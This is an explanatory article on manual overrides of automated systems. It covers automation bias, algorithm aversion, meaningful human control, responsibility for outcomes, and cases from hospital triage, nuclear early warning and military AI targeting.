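# Manual override of automated systems: perceived control, automation bias and responsibility

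## What a manual override is

A manual override lets a person stop, change or replace an automated system's action or recommendation. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot, a driver can brake while cruise control is on, and a judge can set aside a program's risk score for a defendant. The operator is the person who can use the override, whatever their job title. An observer is someone who judges the operator and the system from outside, such as a juror or a newspaper reader.

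Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, covers artificial intelligence systems whose uses the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance counts programs that rank emergency patients by priority, without diagnosing them, as high-risk. The rules apply to these programs from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

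Hospital triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, shows how an override works. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The program uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and whether they came by ambulance to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them. If either of the first two is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with an explanation in ordinary language, and can override it by entering a different one. The nurse's choice affects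 how long the patient waits, because staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 first, while those at level 3 typically wait longer.

Nine hospitals in Shanghai have tried a similar program with four levels. Nurses can accept, question or override its recommendation, and hospital protocols make the nurse responsible for the final decision, as Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*.

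### Forms of override

Overrides come in five main forms. The triage entries below are illustrations, and some go beyond what the American and Shanghai programs allow.

| Form | What the operator does | At the triage desk | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirms each decision before it takes effect | The nurse accepts the suggested level | The patient has no level yet |
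| Veto | Blocks a decision within a set period | The nurse has one minute to reject a level | The program's level stands |
| Adjustment | Changes an output | The nurse turns a level 3 into a level 2 | The program's output stays as it was |
| Takeover | Does the task in place of the running system | The nurse ranks the whole queue by hand after a bus crash | The program goes on ranking |
| Shutdown | Halts the system | The senior nurse switches the program off after a run of odd rankings | The program goes on ranking |

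On a widely used scale of automation, a computer that acts "if the human approves" sits one step below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in kind. A system that needs approval does not act until someone gives it, while a system subject to veto acts unless someone stops it in time. A distracted operator therefore causes a delay when approval is required, but lets an error through when the only safeguard is a veto.

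Shutdown raises a separate problem because the task may continue after the machine stops. Patients keep arriving after the senior nurse has switched the program off, and someone has to rank them. Article 14 refers to halting the system "in a safe state", which is simple for a program that makes recommendations. A car at motorway speed cannot reach such a state within a second, so switching off its automation is effectively a takeover and requires a driver who is ready to steer.

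Some interventions affect only later cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes retraining or redesigning a system among the things an overseer may do, and gives the example of a hospital committee that limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. Such steps can prevent later errors, but they don't help the patient whom the program has already ranked too low.

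### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements using the metaphor of a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the metaphor, says it may come from early drawings of remotely operated machines, in which a control circuit connects a person to the device. It objects that decision systems contain no such circuit, so describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop tells a reader little about who controls what. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find three traditions behind the present use of "human in the loop". The person's role is to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise an attack in the debate over autonomous weapons, and to supply answers from which the system learns in machine learning.

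Baum and Laux keep the terms and define them by what would happen without the person. With a human in the loop, the system's decision takes effect only once a person approves it. Both triage programs work this way, since a patient has no triage level until the nurse enters one. If the program instead placed patients in the queue by itself while the nurse watched the list and could move a name up or down, the nurse would be a human on the loop. If the hospital then stopped letting the nurse edit the list, or if the program sent patients to rooms faster than anyone could read their names, the human would be out of the loop.

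One operator can hold all three positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for a human to correct. Someone may still be able to set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux also count as a kind of control, although it doesn't help once the car is braking.

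Having a person in the loop is not necessarily safer than having one on the loop. A nurse who clicks "accept" for every patient without looking is still in the loop, because no ranking takes effect without the click. Baum and Laux argue that such rubber-stamping is not oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same habit among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

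### Four conditions for using an override

To use an override well, an operator needs authority to act, information that something is wrong, time, and the skill to do better than the system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "competence, training and authority", and to support them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control and intentions matter because someone who cannot concentrate, or does not care to make the effort, will fail even when the other conditions are met.

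Each of the four practical conditions can be missing at a triage desk even when the override works perfectly. For instance, the nurse's screen may accept any triage level, but a ward rule requires a doctor's signature for every departure from the program, and no doctor is free. Fear of blame might also keep nurses from overriding the program. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses in the Shanghai hospitals, all with at least three months' experience of the program. Nurses who felt able to use it, question it or report concerns about it without blame also held more favourable views of it. The survey measured attitudes at a single point in time and did not count overrides, so it does not show whether fear keeps nurses from disagreeing with the program.

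A person who can override a program may lack the information needed to see that it is wrong, without realizing it. Levin and colleagues do not list medication among the American program's inputs. A patient who is bleeding internally usually has a fast pulse, but beta blockers, a common heart drug, can hold the pulse down, so a program that relies on vital signs may rank the patient too low. A nurse at the bedside could notice pale, clammy skin. A nurse working from a screen in another room can also change the level, but would not see the skin and so would have no reason to change it. Even a nurse at the bedside may miss the sign or misread it, since Gaube and colleagues distinguish having a cue available from noticing it and from interpreting it correctly.

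A triage nurse has three to five minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The program gives its answer in seconds. To dispute it, the nurse may have to repeat a measurement or phone a relative, and with twenty people waiting, there is only time to agree.

Skill is the hardest of the four to check from outside. A newly trained nurse may sense that a level 4 is wrong without knowing whether it should be a 3 or a 1. The override then replaces the program's error with the nurse's own. Long use of automation can also weaken an operator's skill, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

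In these cases, actual control differs from perceived control. Actual control is the operator's power to change the outcome when the system is wrong. Perceived control is how far a person believes they can determine the outcome. The nurse in the other room may feel fully in charge but have almost no actual control over the bleeding patient's place in the queue. Conversely, a nurse whose hospital would back any reasonable override may believe that management forbids it, and go along with a ranking they could have changed. Observers also form beliefs about how much control the operator has, often knowing only that an override button exists.

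Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar point in September 2026: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026), who quotes the committee in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that an override offers little assurance if operators understand it poorly, lack the time to use it, or work for an organisation that discourages its use. Philosophers and lawyers call the stricter standard meaningful human control, which requires that people be able to shape what a system does and answer for it. One influential version has two requirements, known as tracking and tracing.

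### Errors in relying on a system

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an example in which an AI model leaves a finding out of its report and the clinician, who trusts the report, misses it too. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. A triage nurse commits one by entering the suggested level 4 for a patient who is visibly struggling to breathe.

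Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, often after seeing it err. A nurse who once watched the program send a heart attack patient to the waiting room may ignore it for months, even if its rankings are more accurate overall than the nurse's. Operators with automation bias override too little and those with algorithm aversion override too much, so the number of overrides alone is not enough to identify either problem.

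### Three kinds of responsibility

When an automated system does harm, "who was responsible?" can be a question about causes, about blame or about the law.

People are causally responsible for an outcome if they made a difference to it, which depends partly on whether they are in the loop or on the loop. A nurse in the loop is a necessary cause of every ranking, but according to Baum and Laux, a nurse on the loop is a necessary cause of a particular ranking only after stepping in, because watching without intervening makes no causal difference to it. If that nurse deserves blame for a missed error, there must be another reason, such as a duty to watch.

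Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), it typically requires both a causal link to the harm and enough understanding of the situation. In the paper's experiment, participants oversaw an AI system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These were their own impressions, and an observer might judge the participants more harshly. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine's behaviour causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

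Legal responsibility means having to answer for the harm under the law, by paying damages, losing a licence or going to prison. It can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. A person can bear one of the three kinds of responsibility without the others. Suppose the patient on beta blockers dies in the waiting room after the nurse accepted a level 4. The nurse's click helped cause the delay, but the nurse may deserve little moral blame, having had three minutes, a normal pulse reading and no record of the drug. A court could still hold the nurse or the hospital liable, depending on local negligence law and on what the protocol specified about the final decision.

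### Four views of the override

Writers take four main views of manual overrides. The first is that an override is a safeguard, because a person catches the errors that remain after design and testing. Article 14 gives human oversight this purpose. The second is that an override helps win acceptance, because people are more willing to use a system whose output they can change. The third is that people cannot reliably supervise automation, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI makes them worse at it. The fourth is that an override moves blame onto the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

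The views are partly compatible, since an override button could reassure nurses yet leave most errors uncorrected and lead people to blame the nurses for them. The views differ on the facts of how often operators notice that a system is wrong, whether they correct more errors than they introduce when they step in, and whether observers blame them according to the control they really had or simply because they had a button. They also differ on the value of feeling in control when operators have little actual control.

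## The case for keeping a person in control

People who see the override as a safeguard argue that engineers build a system for the situations they foresee and give it the data they can collect. A person on the spot may know something that is missing from the data, or may recognise a situation the engineers did not foresee. If the decision turns out badly, that person can also explain it to the people it harmed and accept the consequences, which no machine can do.

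### Petrov's false alarm

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear decisions are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The centre's computers, which processed satellite signals, indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. No missiles came, and investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

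Petrov explained in later interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Radar operators, whose equipment worked independently of the satellites, had seen nothing. The satellites could detect a flash of light, but the system did not assess whether an attack with five missiles made sense. Petrov did not know that clouds had caused the warning, but he saw that it fitted badly with everything else he knew.

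The Petrov story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Petrov had no veto over any missile, because the warning system didn't launch missiles by itself and the leaders above him would still have had to order a counterattack. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He also told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues, all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm if they had been on shift. The outcome therefore depended partly on who was on duty. People also remember Petrov because he was right. If an officer had acted on the same doubts during a real attack, the Soviet Union would have lost most of its warning time. The case shows that a person can catch such an error, but it doesn't show how often people do.

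The kind of judgement Petrov used may also fade as people work with AI. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced intelligence analysts from following a "gut feeling", which they need to spot rare exceptions.

The case for manual override doesn't depend on people being better than machines in general. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways a human overseer can reduce harm. The overseer can take over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, can detect individual errors and decide whether to override them, or, most demandingly, can work with the system so that the two together do better than either would alone. The argument for a human safeguard requires only the first or the second. A triage program could rank patients more accurately than any nurse on an ordinary evening and still need a nurse to take over when a chemical leak sends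 in forty people with symptoms absent from its training data.

The argument that someone must answer for a decision would hold even if machines made fewer errors than people. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, derives "responsibility" from Latin words for pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to other people and treating everyone affected by an act of force as a human being, not a data point. Schwarz objects that work on "responsible AI" in the military focuses on legal compliance, although a lawful act may still be wrong. In a hospital, a program can list the readings behind a level 4, but it cannot owe the patient's family an explanation, as a nurse who really made the decision can.

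### From "human judgment" to "meaningful human control"

Most of the theory behind this view comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", wording the department kept in its 2023 revision. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It permits such weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use.

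In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that human judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. On this reading, the directive does not require anyone to watch the attack or be able to override the weapon during it.

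Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In April 2013 it called on the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group wanted a judgement about each attack, whereas under the American wording one judgement made before a mission could cover every strike that followed. It chose the word "meaningful" to exclude empty forms of control, such as a person pressing "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

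Article 36 later set out what control would require. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the technology, the intended result and the surroundings in which the weapon will operate. People must exercise judgement and act in time, with a chance to intervene, and someone must be accountable. Most of these requirements concern what happens before anyone tries to override the system.

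Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control". Later drafts of a possible agreement referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and made the amount of each required depend on the context.

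The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament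 chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The United States and China made a looser commitment in the same month. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

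The two countries had been more specific in 2024, when they stated jointly that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That statement is about one decision that a machine may not make, whereas "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of a thousand targets.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the slogan "meaningful human control". They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of personal responsibility. On that account, people control an action in the way that responsibility requires when it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who washes their hands compulsively lacks this kind of control, because they go on washing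 even when they have an excellent reason to stop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both ideas to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, rather than to a single person. Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, which requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, however many devices stand between a person and the result. Ownership became the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

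When tracking is applied to a triage desk, the nurse, the program and the ward's rules count as one arrangement. It should rank patients by medical urgency, sickest first, and the test is whether the ranking would change if the facts that bear on urgency did. Suppose the patient on beta blockers who is bleeding internally has the same age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure as another patient who is not bleeding. The program, which has no medication data, ranks the two alike. If a nurse at the bedside notices the bleeding patient's clammy skin and enters a level 2, the ranking responds to that patient's greater need, and the arrangement passes the test even though the program alone would fail. If the nurse is in another room, the arrangement fails too, because neither the nurse nor the program responds to the difference between the patients.

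Tracking also requires the ranking to stay the same when only irrelevant facts change. A nurse who uses the override to move a colleague's cousin up the queue makes the arrangement respond to the wrong reason. Operators who can correct a program can also spoil a correct result, and the safeguard argument assumes that they mostly use the override to make corrections.

Tracing works backwards from the ranking to the people behind it, who include the nurse, the committee that approved the program and the developers. The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the program and accept that they must answer for it. Suppose a developer knows that the program ignores medication but assumes that the hospital answers for every ranking, while the nurse accepts full responsibility but has no way of learning about the gap in the data. If nobody else meets both requirements, the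 arrangement fails the condition, even though the nurse can change any level on the screen.

The table compares four arrangements for hospital emergencies. The first three concern the bleeding patient, and the fourth is an automatic alarm that calls a resuscitation team when a patient's heart stops.

| Arrangement | Override available? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bedside nurse knows that the program ignores medication, has time to check, and accepts responsibility | Yes | Met, if the nurse notices the signs | Met |
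| The same nurse works from a screen in another room | Yes | Not met | Met |
| The bedside nurse cannot learn of the gap, and the developers who know of it leave responsibility to the hospital | Yes | Met, if the nurse notices the signs | Not met |
| Nobody can cancel the alarm, but a medical director understands its limits and answers for it | No | Met | Met |

An override is not sufficient for meaningful control, because the nurse in the other room has one and the bleeding still has no effect on what the system does. It is not necessary either. Doctors can decide in advance that a stopped heart takes priority over almost everything else on the ward, and a sensor can detect one. A loose electrode will sometimes summon the team unnecessarily, but the director can accept those false alarms for the sake of speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise held that people can have meaningful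 control over a system without operating it directly.

An override is most useful when a system's designers could not list all the facts that matter, because a person can notice an unforeseen fact and act on it. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported an attack of five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false partly because a real attack was unlikely to be so small, which the system did not take into account. He also knew the system's weaknesses and expected to answer for his decision. His superiors questioned him and reprimanded him for failing to keep the log that night.

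The theory has weaknesses. Both conditions come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave no threshold at which control becomes meaningful. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. A targeting system might respond perfectly to a commander who is willing to kill twenty civilians for one fighter. Anyone who says the system fails the tracking condition has to argue that the commander's reasons are morally wrong, and no engineering test can settle that. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who may be a designer far from the harm. Experimenters have since studied whether observers blame people in line with these conditions.

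### Errors that passed through human hands

Critics of the safeguard view point out that people were present in several recent failures. In a September article for CNN, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed one of them. During the spring 2026 war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

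Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the account of CNN's four unnamed sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

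The chatbot could not send an aircraft anywhere and every step needed a person, so Bessent's formula about human involvement would have changed nothing. Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

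That diagnosis goes somewhat beyond the public facts. Nobody has disclosed whether the analyst read the manifest, had evidence against the chatbot's answer, or was working to a deadline. Ignoring contrary evidence would be a commission error, but if the analyst had no such evidence, they may have lacked the information that any override requires. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* (Feng, 2026), CNN also could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch answered CNN's questions.

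Equally little is known about the people who stopped the operation. If a rule required them to check the raw intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late. If someone merely happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck, much as it had with Petrov. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-produced information, which makes the second explanation more plausible but does not establish it. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires an organisation to assign the task deliberately, often to several people. The officials in this case provided a second check, whether or not anyone had planned it.

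In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

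If that account is accurate, the only mistake a reviewer could catch was the marking of a woman. The reviewer would not notice that the system had marked a man who merely shared a militant's name. The army disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's report does not give the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected or the error rate after review. Without those figures, nobody outside the army can calculate how many errors the reviewers removed.

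Defenders of human control reply that the people in these cases had only nominal control. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking a target's sex approves a computer's proposal without understanding the situation, which is almost exactly what Article 36's standard rules out. The reviewer also fails the tracking condition, because they would give the same approval whether the man was a fighter or a civilian. These defenders see Lavender as a reason to give reviewers more time and better evidence, or to forbid attacks that nobody has time to assess, but not as evidence that people would fail with adequate time and evidence.

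The reply is sound as far as it goes, but if defenders of the safeguard view treat every failure as proof that control was nominal, no failure can count against their view. They therefore have to state the conditions for real control in advance and accept the results where an organisation has met them. Some of these conditions are easy to check before anyone is harmed, such as how long a reviewer has for each case, whether they see evidence from outside the system, and whether anyone ever rejects a recommendation. The Lavender procedure, as reported, would fail the first two. Too little is public about the Chinese ship to judge whether it would meet them.

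In late February 2026, a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces hit about 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school had gone unnoticed among systems that did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which drew on a *Los Angeles Times* report. An officer with the power to cancel the strike could have saved the school only if the note had reached them. Keating writes that outdated data probably caused the strike and that Maven's role remains in question. Palantir has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. If the change works, it will improve tracking without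 giving anyone a new override.

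## The case for an override as a way to win acceptance

An override can improve results even if the operator never corrects an error with it. On the acceptance view, its main value is that it gets people to use a system they would often refuse if they couldn't change it. If the system performs better than they do, using it with a few bad changes still gives better results than ignoring it.

People commonly refuse to use algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 per cent used algorithms to make predictions, despite decades of research showing that evidence-based formulas predict better than people. In experiments the same researchers published a year earlier, most participants were happy to rely on an algorithm they knew nothing about. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more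 likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with a sample from the military academy at West Point on an aircraft identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. Reluctance after visible mistakes matters more in practice, because nearly every system makes some.

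### Small adjustments

Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and learned that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. They earned $5 if their average error was within 5 points, a dollar less for each further 5 points, and nothing beyond 25.

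Most participants first had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own, made without seeing the model's. The researchers randomly varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A separate group made no such choice; they saw each of the model's forecasts and used it as they liked. A second experiment, with 816 people online and a top bonus of 50 cents, tested tighter limits on changing the forecasts.

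| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% | None |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 points |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 points on each | 76% | 4.7 points |
| Online | None | 47% | None |
| Online | Up to 10 points on each | 71% | 5.0 points |
| Online | Up to 5 points on each | 71% | 2.6 points |
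| Online | Up to 2 points on each | 68% | 1.3 points |

In the laboratory, people were more than twice as likely to use the model when they could make changes. Online, cutting the limit on changes from 10 points to 2 made no detectable difference, and people used only about half to two-thirds of the change they were allowed.

Even moving every forecast two points in the right direction would at best reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5. Under the online payment rule, participants would have earned 20 cents either way. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not a lot. They tested only limits between 2 and 10 points, so a one-point limit might have put people off and a 20-point limit might have attracted more people.

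A third experiment tested whether people would still accept the model after seeing it err. Each of 818 people made ten forecasts under an assigned rule, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent now chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been unable to adjust it. Having been free to change the forecasts apparently made people more willing to give up that freedom. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may have another cause. People who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how bad theirs would have been.

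An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues also reported that only the people who could not adjust the model became less satisfied and less confident after learning about its errors. The final version omits this result because participants had seen two other methods on offer before they gave their second ratings, and the comparison could have affected those ratings.

The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a further test with 2,014 people, permission to adjust forecasts by up to five points raised the share choosing an algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem more willing to rely on any imperfect adviser if they can alter the advice.

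### How harmful changes can reduce the average error

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, for a bonus of up to £5. The average hour had 190 rentals, and the model was wrong by about 80. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

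The mean error was 128 bikes with no adjustment, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free adjustment, although most changes made the model's predictions worse. The explanation lies in who used the model. If a share *p* of a group relies on it with an average error of *m*, and the rest forecast alone with an average error of *h*, then

average error = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

An override raises *m* a little, because people make some good predictions worse. It also raises *p*, so fewer people incur the much larger error *h*.

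If the people who took the model unchanged had its usual error of 80 bikes, the published averages imply that those in the same group who forecast alone had an average error of about 179. If the lone forecasters in the limited-adjustment group did equally badly, the people there who adjusted the model had an average error of about 85. Their changes added about 5 bikes to the model's error per forecast, while each person whom the override persuaded to use the model reduced their error by more than 90. On this rough calculation, the changes could have added about 30 bikes to the model's error before they cancelled out the gain from more people using it.

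With free adjustment, everyone saw the model's prediction and nobody forecast alone. The group had few of the very large errors that people made without help. Its average of 100 suggests that unlimited changes did more damage than limited ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people did better in the second round if the adjustable option they were offered had a 10-point limit than if it had none.

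Bohlen and colleagues counted only 68 participants who beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. This may be because people can find a model's weak spots once they see its output. Some may also have been lucky, since small changes to a good forecast will sometimes improve it by chance, while someone forecasting alone starts out much less accurate.

The gain depends on people being free to refuse the model. If an organisation can make everyone use the model unchanged, *p* is already 1, and an override helps only if people's changes improve the results. In the first round of the third experiment, where participants had no choice of method, those who had to accept the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. The acceptance argument is therefore strongest for customers, who can go elsewhere, and for professionals who can ignore a recommendation.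 Dietvorst and colleagues add that employees who have to use an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied and press for a change.

Higher uptake does not guarantee better results, even when people can refuse to use the model. The earlier draft describes a task in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount raised the model's uptake from 47 to 77 per cent, but this group was no more accurate than people who could change nothing. Some made large changes that made the forecasts worse, and those who still refused the model forecast especially badly. Sele and Chugunova's 2024 experiment also found higher uptake with lower accuracy.

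Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly replicated the main finding with paid participants recruited through two websites. They also tested control over how the model was built. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Combining control over the model with control over its output worked no better than either alone. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites similar evidence from business forecasting, where giving users a say in choosing the model can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter its forecasts.

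Explaining a model may be a poor substitute for giving people control over it. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants graphs of how each factor affected the prediction. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

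### Why a little control appeals to people

People may want to adjust a forecast because they think they can catch the model's mistakes. According to the earlier draft, people tend to believe that algorithms weigh information more consistently, but that humans are better at learning from errors and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this has good reason to want an override, and should want a large one, since a two-point change cannot correct a forecast that is wrong by 40. But small and large limits on adjustment were equally popular, which suggests that catching errors is not the whole explanation.

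Ownership fits the small limits better, because even a minor change might make people feel that the final decision is theirs. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that adjusting a prediction may have this effect, but neither team measured the feeling. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency first among the causes. In surveys about automated cars, people also express a wish to keep some control by saying they want a manual mode.

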